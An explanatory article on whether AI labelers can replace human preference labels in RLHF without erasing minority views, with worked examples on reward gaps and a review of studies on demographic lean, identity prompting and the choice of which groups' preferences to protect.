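# When AI feedback can replace human preference labels without erasing minority views

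## How preference labels train an assistant, and how a minority can vanish from them

Preference training is the stage of building an AI assistant in which developers adjust a language model using judgments about which of two answers is better. Before this stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing and then to imitate good answers written by people. In the original form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the judgments, but language models now make many of them. A language model used this way is called an AI labeler, and its judgments are called AI feedback.

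Some disagreements between labelers are mistakes, as when one overlooks a wrong date. Others come from values or taste, such as how frankly an assistant should discuss a religious custom or whether a condolence letter may contain a joke. More care will not settle this second kind of disagreement, and a prompt that raises one is a contested prompt. A group is any set of people that the developer has defined beforehand, by demographic traits or by shared opinions. If a group tends to prefer a different answer from most people on contested prompts, its preference can disappear from the labels, from the model that learns from them, or from the assistant's answers. Any of these losses is erasure. A developer who wants to replace people with an AI labeler needs to know whether the replacement causes erasure that human labels would have prevented, and that depends on how labels shape the assistant's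 answers.

### From a label to an answer

Training starts with preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two candidate answers. A preference label records which answer a labeler marked as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred the second answer. Developers like comparisons because most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

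An assistant in training keeps producing new answers, far more than people could compare. Developers therefore use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer to any prompt a score, its reward. Usually they take a language model and swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

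P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it.

Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the collected labels most probable. For a single pair with many labels, one can invert the formula by hand. The best gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B.

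Then comes the reinforcement learning. The assistant generates answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they began with, because unrestrained optimization tends to find text that scores well and reads badly. The labels themselves play no part in this step. Whatever the scores leave out, the assistant cannot learn. (Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, does without a separate reward model, but as Liu and colleagues point out it keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and the idea of one underlying score per answer.)

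The formula doesn't account for who the labeler is, so each answer gets one reward for everybody. Liu and colleagues note that this assumes all labelers share one preference mechanism, and warn that a single reward can systematically favor majority groups. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues say that RLHF relies on two approximations. The first is that scores can replace pairwise preferences, and the second is that a reward model will still work on answers unlike those it learned from. All this applies even when humans provide all the labels.

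### Labels from a language model

AI feedback began at Anthropic with *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. They wrote a "constitution" of sixteen principles. In the first stage, a model drafted answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, critiqued each draft against a principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the rewrites.

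In the second stage, that model produced two answers to each prompt, and another language model acted as the AI labeler. The labeler received the conversation, the two answers and one principle drawn at random. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers presented the choice as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability the labeler assigned to each option, so a label could be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B instead of a single vote for A. Training then continued as in RLHF.

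Bai and colleagues replaced human labels with AI labels only for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human-labeled comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than assistants trained on human labels of harm. The researchers describe their choice of principles as ad hoc and say that a larger set of stakeholders should redo it. People will differ over what a wise and polite person would say in response to a contested prompt, but the AI labeler gives a single verdict.

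Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one reward model on people's labels and another on a language model's labels, then used each to train an assistant. The three tasks were helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summarizing Reddit posts. The labeler was the large version of Google's PaLM 2, and the assistants were the smallest version. Human evaluators compared the assistants' outputs with those of a baseline, the same small model before this training.

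| Task and measure | Baseline | Human labels | AI labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries: how often evaluators preferred them to the baseline's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: how often evaluators preferred it to the baseline's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers that evaluators rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the assistant trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither result was distinguishable from a tie. Both assistants wrote longer summaries than the baseline. Correcting for length reduced their win rates against the baseline to 61% for human labels and 59% for AI labels, but hardly changed how they compared with each other. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs 6 cents and a human label 67 cents.

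The models are long out of date, but the design of the comparison still matters because it measured average preference. Three people rated each item, and the results pool all the ratings, with no breakdown by group. A 50% tie could result from everybody being indifferent, or from 15% of the raters choosing the human-label summary nine times in ten while the other 85% chose the AI-label summary 57% of the time. The tasks were also not especially contested, except perhaps harmless dialogue. When Lee and colleagues checked the AI labeler's summary labels against people's, they first dropped every pair on which the human labeler had not been highly confident. This excluded many of the close calls, where one would expect people to differ most.

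Despite the win rates in the same experiments, reward models trained on AI labels were worse than those trained on human labels at predicting fresh human labels on all three tasks: 74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful dialogue, and 69.7% against 72.1% for harmless dialogue. So the AI labels differed from people's in ways that the reward models learned, but average satisfaction with the assistants did not fall. It is not known whose preferences made up the difference. Lee and colleagues warn that AI labels may carry the labeler's biases into the assistant and amplify them.

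AI feedback has since become the default, according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 7* of his course on RLHF. He says an AI label costs less than a cent, compared with one to ten dollars for a human one, although the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also passes on a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias, so if a labeler leans the same way on every contested pair, more of its labels won't correct the lean.

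### A worked example: group M

An invented example shows the effect of such a lean. A developer has a large set of preference pairs, 20% of which are contested. Group M makes up 15% of the assistant's users, and the majority makes up the other 85%. On uncontested pairs, both groups agree with the AI labeler 90% of the time. On contested pairs, the labeler always picks answer A. In the majority, 80% also prefer A, but in M only 30% do and the other 70% prefer B.

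| Agreement with the AI labeler | Majority (85% of users) | Group M (15%) | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncontested pairs (80% of pairs) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Contested pairs (20% of pairs) | 80% | 30% | 72.5% |
| All pairs | 88% | 78% | 86.5% |

The bottom right-hand figure is the pooled agreement, which is how often the AI labels match human labels across all the people. At 86.5%, it looks excellent. Lee and colleagues accepted 78% on summaries, given that human labelers agree with one another on that dataset only 73–77% of the time. Even the average for M, 78%, would not look worrying. The problem is in the 30% cell, and a developer will find it only by measuring agreement with members of M on the contested pairs alone.

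If we train a reward model on labels from a representative sample of users, the share choosing B on contested pairs is 0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 70% = 27.5%. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(72.5/27.5), or about 0.97 in favor of A. Without M in the sample, it would be ln(80/20), or about 1.39, so M's labels narrow the gap but don't reverse the order. With these preferences, M would have to make up more than 60% of the labelers, rather than 15%, for B to score higher.

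If the labels come from the AI labeler, the share choosing B is zero, and the formula no longer has a best gap. A gap of 3 fits the labels better than 0.97, a gap of 5 fits better than 3, and a larger gap always fits better still. The gap grows until something else limits it, and the reward model scores a contested pair as decisively as a settled one. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this growth, in which the preference probabilities converge to 1, as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, and proposes an extra term in the training objective to limit the gap. Stopping the training early also limits it, as do labels that split the vote between A and B, like those in Constitutional AI. When Bai and colleagues had their labeler reason step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, the assistants learned to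 give more extreme answers, and the researchers restricted every label to the range from 40% to 60%.

Such limits do not recover M's preferences. A 60–40 label caps the gap at ln(60/40), about 0.41, which is smaller than the 0.97 from human labels. But the same cap applies to pairs on which M and the majority agree, so it carries no information about M. An unforced probability doesn't either, because 0.9 for A measures the labeler's confidence and would equal the share of people who prefer A only by luck.

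So only the reward model trained on human labels keeps a trace of M. Whether that trace affects the answers users get depends on how hard the developer optimizes. Human labels alone do not protect M, because an assistant that always gives the top-scoring answer will give A on every contested pair, whether the labels came from humans or an AI. A scores higher in both cases, and the size of its lead makes no difference to which answer is chosen.

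Gentler optimization lets the assistant give the minority's answer more often. In the theoretical optimum that Liu and colleagues give for training with a penalty, the assistant's odds of answering A rather than B are its starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting odds are even and the gap is 0.97, then with τ = 1 the assistant answers B 27.5% of the time, the same as the share of human labels for B. With τ = 0.5 it does so 12.6% of the time, and with τ = 0.1 about once in 16,000. (Lee and colleagues' setting corresponds to a τ of roughly 0.05, though a training run that stops early will not reach the optimum.) If AI labels produced a gap of 5, the assistant would answer B only 0.7% of the time even with τ = 1. Using human labels instead of AI labels therefore makes a visible difference to the answers only when the penalty is strong. Even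 then, the assistant gives answer B at random, so members of M see it no more often than anyone else.

A developer cannot identify the minority from the human labels alone, because the 27.5% could come from a group like M or from a uniform population in which everyone usually prefers A but sometimes chooses B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-learning methods, cites a proof that pairwise labels from annotators with different preferences are not enough to identify the underlying mix of preferences, which requires rankings of three or more answers. The practical solution is to record who gave each label, as PRISM does with its 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The developer can then count M's labels separately, or train for the worst-off group instead of the average.

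Researchers and developers can use four main criteria to decide when an AI labeler may take over, and each would catch M's problem at a different point. Under the first, task type, the AI would label only the 80% of pairs that are uncontested, and people would label the rest. The second, validation by group, compares AI labels with those of a human panel one group at a time. This would expose the 30% agreement with M on contested pairs, provided the panel had enough members of M and the analysis kept those pairs separate. Under the third, retained human labels, people would keep labeling some pairs after the switch, so some labels for B would still reach the reward model. The fourth, reward-model accuracy by group, checks the reward model's scores. A reward model that scores A higher on every contested pair will match M's labels on those pairs 30% of the time, whether people or an AI labeler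 supplied its training data.

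## Whether language-model labelers side with majorities

In the example of group M, the AI labeler picked the majority's answer on every contested pair. Researchers disagree about how closely real AI labelers resemble that one. Most of their evidence comes from ratings of single texts, such as how offensive a comment is, because few public datasets contain both several people's labels for the same preference pair and information about those people. Even PRISM had only one participant per conversation, as Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?*, so no two people judged the same answers.

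### Small differences between demographic groups

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that the problem is small. The study used four datasets in which people had rated English texts and reported their gender, education and, in three of the datasets, race. Two datasets covered toxicity, one in social media posts and the other in comments on Wikipedia edits. The other two, from a collection called POPQUORN, covered the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labeled each text under three differently worded prompts, producing 75,223 annotations.

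Brown and colleagues then recorded whether each annotation matched each person's rating of the same text. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds of a match when the others stayed fixed. The factors were the rater's gender, race and education, the prompt, and the label entropy, which measures how evenly the human raters split over a text.

The probabilities of agreeing with one demographic group over another were all between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The group the models agreed with more often also varied by dataset. It was white raters for offensiveness and politeness, but non-white raters for the toxicity of social media posts. Within a dataset, the three models usually agreed more often with the same group, which suggests that the difference came from the task or the pool of raters more than from any one model. Label entropy predicted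 agreement far better than any demographic trait. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern when language models label data.

This is good evidence against the worry that language models side with white, college-educated men on every task, but weaker evidence about majorities in general. A labeler that always sided with the majority would match 90% of people where they split nine to one and 60% where they split six to four. Its agreement would therefore fall as entropy rises, as Brown and colleagues observed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern for 13 models, whose average agreement with a held-out person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. An even-handed labeler would also agree with people less often on divided texts, so we can't tell from the entropy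 result whether a model sides with the majority.

The narrow range of probabilities also leaves some room for erasure. A probability of 0.55 means that the odds of a match are about 1.22 times as high for one group as for the other. In the original example, the labeler matched the majority on 88% of all pairs and group M on 78%, which would give 0.67, well outside the range. But suppose that only 4% of pairs are contested, instead of 20%. If the labeler still matches the majority on 80% of those pairs and M on 30%, its overall agreement is 89.6% with the majority and 87.6% with M, which gives 0.55. A 50-point gap on contested pairs can fit inside the reported range if such pairs are rare. They were probably not that rare in these datasets, which Brown and colleagues chose because people disagree about such texts. Still, their regressions estimate one effect per trait across all texts and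 don't estimate it separately for the most divided ones.

Brown and colleagues also used very broad groups, dividing people into white and non-white, men and non-men, and those with and without a college education. Combining groups that differ from the average in opposite directions can hide both differences. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports an example in the POPQUORN politeness ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored emails 0.028 above the overall average and Asian raters 0.027 below it. The problem is common in this literature. *Missing the Margins* (2025), a review of research on how well language models represent demographic groups, found that 47% of the papers with positive conclusions never specified which racial categories they had studied.

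### Finer groups and real preference pairs

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models on rating offensiveness, politeness and the intimacy of tweets, keeping Black, Asian and white raters separate. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings from each group. Their similarity score depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. When the prompt didn't mention identity, most models came closest to the ratings of white and college-educated raters. The models matched men's and women's ratings equally well.

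Among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, the average score was 0.047 higher for white raters than for Black raters, equivalent to moving about 19% of the probability by one point on the five-point scale. Some of the gap is an artifact, because smaller groups supply fewer ratings per text, which makes their distributions rougher. When Occhipinti and colleagues matched the number of raters, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models.

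Earlier work points the same way. Sun and Choi (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, found that most of nine models matched white raters more closely than Black or Asian raters on POPQUORN. Brown and colleagues also found a lean towards white raters on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports that, for both GPT-4o and Claude, the distance between the model's offensiveness ratings and a person's grew by 0.01 points for each year of the person's age. These findings are not fully independent, because POPQUORN is used repeatedly. Its offensiveness ratings come from 262 people, of whom 65 are non-white, and any peculiarity of those 65 will affect every study that uses their ratings. The main disagreement is over how much a lean of this size matters and whether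 it extends to other tasks.

For preference pairs, the closest evidence is Jha's analysis of MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Three recent open-weight models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts', counting only pairs on which the model's choice stayed the same when Jha swapped the order of the answers. Over all pairs the gap was 2.2 to 4.3 points, which was within the margin of error for two of the models. Swapping the order had a much larger effect, reversing the models' choices on 24% to 45% of pairs. Crowdworkers and experts are not demographic groups, and the pairs weren't selected for being contested, so the result is weak evidence about a group like M. It does show that a labeler's measured agreement with "humans" depends on which humans the developer hired.

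### Neutral answers, decisive labels

A labeler could agree equally often with every group and still erase the disagreements between them. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) built the No-Consensus Benchmark to test how models handle questions that divide people. It draws on ten datasets of questions with two defensible answers, including moral dilemmas, social norms, political controversies, unsolved scientific problems and matters of taste. When a dataset recorded people's votes, they generally kept questions on which no more than 70% gave the same answer.

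They tested five models in four roles. In the first, a model answered the question itself and could call it debatable. In the second, it read a short answer defending each side and scored each separately on a scale of 0 to 10. In the third, it compared the two answers side by side and could declare a tie. In the fourth, it judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself. The researchers counted a response as neutral if the model called the question debatable, gave equal scores or declared a tie. The table shows their results averaged over the ten datasets, weighted equally.

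| Share of neutral responses | Answering | Scoring separately | Comparing a pair | Judging a debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 38% | 0.3% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 29% | 0.4% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 13% | 38% |
| Average | 70% | 39% | 6% | 33% |

AI labelers usually compare pairs of answers, and neutrality almost disappeared when models did this. So a developer who gets a balanced reply from a model in a chat about abortion or vegetarianism learns very little about how it will label answers on those subjects.

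The roles are not perfectly comparable, because a model can without contradiction rate a question as debatable and judge one of two answers to it better written. Radharapu and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that they often concerned reasoning and presentation. Equal scores on an 11-point scale will also sometimes be a coincidence. But the judges' choices also showed some patterns in substance, often favoring saving more lives in moral dilemmas and defaulting to "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence. The reward model is trained on the choices without the reasons for them, so when an answer loses on style, the loss also counts against its viewpoint. The five models are from 2023 and 2024, and current models may declare ties more often.

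Decisive labels can do damage even when the labeler favors neither group. If two groups of equal size, P and Q, disagree on 100 pairs and the labeler sides with each group on 50, a test like Brown and colleagues' would find no lean. But on every pair, half the people preferred the answer the labeler rejected, and the labels don't record that preference. Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that the AI does. Here, that changes a human probability of 50% to 0% or 100% on every pair.

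A single human label also picks only one answer per pair, but developers usually divide the pairs among many people, so the less popular answer still wins some pairs, as answer B did in the example of group M. A single AI labeler, however, applies the same preferences to every pair.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how stable that taste is in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. On pairs that divided the models, two models agreed on the overall winner 49.8% of the time and on the attributes 84.3% of the time. For example, the 19 models that compared two home-workout plans split 8 to 11 over which was better, but all judged the same plan more specific. The models mostly agreed on the answers' qualities but weighted them differently. Each model's weights were similar in both halves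 of the data, so choosing a labeler means choosing one set of priorities for the whole dataset. Pooling several labelers would bring back some disagreement, but the models would not necessarily split the way users do.

High agreement with human majorities can obscure this loss. In an experiment on persuasive arguments, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people preferred the same argument 56% of the time, while a language model matched the majority preference 72% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the majority contained only about 65% of the people on average. If the model's matches were spread evenly across the pairs, it would agree with an individual person about 0.72 × 65% + 0.28 × 35% = 57% of the time. That is about as often as two people agree with each other, which doesn't justify using the model for every label.

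### Telling the labeler whose view to take

One proposed remedy is to name an identity in the prompt and ask the labeler to judge as a member of that group would. Researchers use the same kind of prompt to simulate survey respondents and users. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) compared seven models on seven datasets and found that identity prompts can improve a model's predictions of human labels, but it advised care in sensitive applications.

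The most encouraging result on minorities comes from *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave four models a rater's demographic description and asked for a brief explanation and a rating from that person's perspective. The models rated offensiveness, politeness, toxicity, the safety of chatbot replies, and how well doctors communicated with cancer patients. Their errors were generally no larger for minority groups than for dominant ones. Exceptions included people without a high school diploma on politeness and people who gave their race as "Other" on doctors' communication.

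Equal errors across groups offer little reassurance when the ratings are inaccurate. The correlation between the best overall model's ratings and people's ranged from 0.20 to 0.50, depending on the task. On politeness and doctors' communication, every model had larger errors than a rule that always guesses the average rating. That rule ignores identity, yet it could also produce similar errors for every group. Xu and colleagues compared the prompted models with this rule and with random guessing, but those comparisons don't establish whether naming an identity improved a model's ratings. They found such ratings somewhat useful as extra training data for a model that predicts how individual raters will respond, though ratings from randomly chosen identities helped more than ratings from carefully selected ones. They recommend using synthetic ratings sparingly and "never as substitutes for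 real, diverse human judgments".

Occhipinti and colleagues compared models' ratings with and without an identity in the prompt. For base models, which have had no instruction tuning, naming an identity brought the ratings closer to the group's in 10 of 11 cases. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it improved the match for five, made no difference for two and worsened it for five. The match worsened mostly on offensiveness, where asking a model to judge as a Black rater reduced its similarity to actual Black raters by 0.074. The drop for Black women was 0.087, the largest in the study.

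This appears to happen because the prompts push ratings in one direction regardless of what the group thinks. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost identical to the average, but the prompt still raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The same upward push helped on politeness, because the models had been rating emails too harshly for everybody. Only 5 of the 11 identity prompts moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed. Sun and Choi also found that identity prompts brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made matters worse.

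Free-text answers show more clearly what models draw on when prompted with an identity. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from 3,200 people with those of four models prompted with 16 identities. Some participants wrote as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. For several identities, the models' answers were more like the imitations. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the faces of people at the border. Researchers at Penn State found similar caricatures in more than 1,500 AI personas, which overemphasized racial markers.

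Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure, which they call flattening. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-4's answers typically fell into only three across 100 attempts. Increasing the randomness of its output made the text incoherent before its answers became as diverse as people's. The researchers attribute flattening to training that rewards the most likely text, and expect it to persist in newer models trained the same way.

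Their models, which date from 2023, showed no sign of imitating outsiders on rating tasks, because naming an identity barely changed the answers. Occhipinti and colleagues reached a harsher verdict on ratings with newer models. The earlier finding is also compatible with Xu and colleagues' result. If half a group rates a comment 2 and the other half rates it 4, a model that always answers 3 matches the group's average exactly but no member's rating.

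Learning from a group's labels may work better than naming the group. Cao and colleagues kept each model's attribute judgments fixed and learned new weights for them from a dataset's existing preference labels. With 256 labels from each data source, this raised agreement with held-out labels by 1.7 to 4.1 points for the four models they tested. They fitted the weights to whole datasets, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a minority within one.

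### Leaning and lost variation

These studies measure two failures. A labeler leans towards a group if, over many pairs, its labels match that group's preferences more often than another group's. It removes variation if its labels for a given kind of pair are more uniform than people's. If a share p of people prefer answer A, the variance of their labels is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and zero for unanimity. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that shares of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance, 0.16, although they favor opposite answers. A labeler can therefore match the amount of disagreement among people and still favor the minority's answer.

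Comparing agreement rates between groups, as Brown and colleagues did, shows whether a labeler favors one group. To detect lost variation, a developer has to compare the split in the AI's labels with the split among people on the same items. Radharapu and colleagues did this for the datasets with recorded human votes and found that the most consistent judges were the furthest from the human distribution. Saving a labeler's probabilities instead of its single choice may not recover the lost variation. On a measure where 0 means all the probability is on one rating and 1 means it is spread evenly, Occhipinti and colleagues' base models averaged 0.92 and their instruction-tuned models 0.27. Some variation is also no better than none, because a labeler whose choice changes when the answers swap places, as Jha's did, produces mixed labels that have nothing to do with differences between people.

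Correcting a labeler's lean can still leave out the variation within groups. Suppose identity prompts worked far better than they do, and the labeler always gave the usual choice of whichever group it was told to represent. If the developer asked it to speak for the majority on 85% of contested pairs and for group M on the other 15%, answer B, M's usual choice, would win 15% of the labels. Among real users B would win 27.5%, with 17 of those points coming from members of the majority who prefer it. The labels would give M its exact share but leave out these majority members, who outnumber the members of M who prefer B.

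## Choosing whose preferences to protect

The majority members who prefer answer B have not counted as a group so far, because the example defined only M. Any check that compares AI labels with people's labels group by group needs a list of groups in advance, and it can find only losses to groups on that list.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, gives an example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people prefer answer A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two shares still matches the population as a whole exactly, because both choose A half the time. If the developer never recorded the trait that separates the groups, they cannot detect the error from the remaining data.

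Searching the labels for the division of people with the widest disagreement is an unreliable way to find the groups, because the search always finds something. Twenty people can be divided into two camps in 524,287 ways, and some of those camps will differ sharply by chance. On a single pair, the widest gap is the 100-point gap between the people who chose A and the people who chose B, and the developer learns nothing from it.

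The size of a gap doesn't show whether a group's preference deserves protection, either. Suppose 70% of a group would like the assistant to mock immigrants, 20% of everyone else agrees, and the group makes up 15% of users, exactly the same figures as for M. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that we can't work out what we ought to do from what people already choose or believe, because those people could be mistaken.

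### Four ways to draw the list

Legally protected traits such as race, sex and religion are the obvious starting point, although the law also limits collecting data on some of them. A developer can settle on this list before seeing any labels, and it covers many groups that have faced discrimination. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, collected safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations from 252 people in the US and India. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% rated the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

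Grouping raters by a single trait can hide differences that appear only when traits are combined. In Homan and colleagues' statistical model, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect for most groups, but the combination did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. Recording both groups only as "Asian women" could hide these differences. But finer categories soon contain too few raters. The study's eight racial categories, two main genders, three age bands and two main levels of education make 96 combinations, with fewer than three raters per combination.

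Much disagreement also remains within any demographic group. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that adding raters' traits to a fine-tuned model's input hardly improved its predictions for people who were not in its training data. Protecting group M's preference for B does not help the members of M who prefer A.

For offensive text, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, choose whichever group each text might demean. They argue that these people bear the harm and usually know most about it. Their system predicts which group a text targets and then how offensive that group's members would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, its average error in predicting the target group's mean rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who the raters were.

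This method includes the relevant people even when they are few, but it needs a target group, and some texts, such as a joke in a condolence letter, don't have one. It also struggles with texts that set two groups against each other. On 100 texts that the researchers checked by hand, the system named exactly the right groups only 58% of the time. Members of a target group also disagree among themselves, so Fleisig and colleagues predict the spread of their ratings as well.

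Clusters of shared opinion can include people whom no trait unites, such as the majority members who prefer B. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe this as forming groups after collecting the feedback instead of before. Opinions can be informative. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, a person's race, social media use and view of whether toxic comments are a problem together predicted ratings as well as a full demographic profile did. (They divided their data by text, so most of the people in the test had probably appeared in training too, which may be why traits helped them more than they helped in *Beyond Demographics*.)

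Clusters can make the test of a labeler circular. If the developer defines a cluster as the people who chose B, those people will disagree with a labeler that chose A, however good the labeler is. The developer therefore has to define clusters using different questions from the pairs that test the labeler. Wu and Bodhwani add that a cluster can predict labels well without corresponding to any community or stable value. They recommend checking whether the cluster still appears after resampling and with new questions, and asking people whether its description fits them.

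The last option is to treat every individual as a group of one. No one's preferences are averaged away, and no one has to choose between overlapping identities. But one person gives few labels, so a mistake can't be told apart from a sincere view, and a pattern shared across a community may go unnoticed. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how much weight a view deserves when only one person holds it.

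Whichever list a developer uses, a group's size does not determine how well it is served. Fleisig and colleagues' system made some of its smallest errors on ratings by nonbinary people and Native Americans, and some of its largest on ratings by liberals and political independents, who are both common in the US. However, a low error for a tiny group may rest on very few ratings. A group can also be common among users but rare among labelers. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on aging can differ from those of mostly younger crowdworkers. It makes sense to choose groups for the list by their claim to protection, then measure which of them the labels serve badly. Traits can form the core of the list, with target groups added for prompts about harm and opinion clusters used to look for people missed by both.

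### Which disagreements have a claim

Khurana and colleagues identify ambiguous texts as a third source of disagreement, besides mistakes and differences in values or taste. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is reasonable if the evidence is inconclusive or a significant part of the population would accept it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) adds a test based on who bears the consequences. Developers may adapt behavior that mainly affects the user, but they should apply the same standard to everybody for factual accuracy and harm to third parties. Four cases show how these distinctions work.

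If most members of a group believe that antibiotics cure colds, and so prefer answers that agree, they have no claim to have that preference protected, because evidence settles the question and the mistake could hurt them. Their labels are still worth examining, since a cluster of apparent errors can reveal a fault in the accepted answer. Conitzer and colleagues cite research suggesting that input from diverse people makes collective judgments of fact more accurate. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a correct answer includes one that the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with. That part of the definition is risky here, because it could class a minority's belief as an error just because few people hold it.

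Gârbacea lists length and tone among the things an assistant may freely adapt. A preference for short answers has only a weak claim to protection, but it is easy to satisfy and affects nobody else. If some users want a sentence and others want a page, averaging their preferences produces a length that neither group wants. Letting users set the length works better than treating people who like short answers as a protected group. The claim is stronger if a reading disability makes long answers unusable.

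A woman asks an AI assistant whether her widowed father should move in with her or into a care home. Most members of her religion hold that children owe their parents a home, while most other users would put her health and career first. Her preference has a strong claim to protection because no evidence could show either side to be mistaken and the answer affects how she lives. The claim is hers rather than her religion's, since some members disagree with the rest and she may be one of them. Gârbacea would allow an assistant to adapt to a user on value-laden topics only if the user can see and control the adaptation.

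A wish to see another group demeaned has no claim to protection, however many people share it. Gabriel describes rights as individuals' claims against collectives, and says these claims "resist aggregation", so majority support wouldn't make the wish legitimate. Deciding what counts as demeaning is harder, because people dispute, for example, whether harsh criticism of a religion demeans its believers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) proposes a collective procedure for drawing such boundaries, in which people rule out only indefensible options and leave the rest open.

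*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to hold AI systems to the norms of their social role and treat preferences as evidence. A tutor bound by the ethics of teaching could then refuse to write a pupil's essay, even if the pupil would prefer that. Such norms settle some cases, but people also disagree about what a good tutor should teach.

### What protection would look like

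Suppose a developer accepts that M's preference for B deserves protection. Sorensen and colleagues set out three possible aims for an assistant, and erasure means something different under each.

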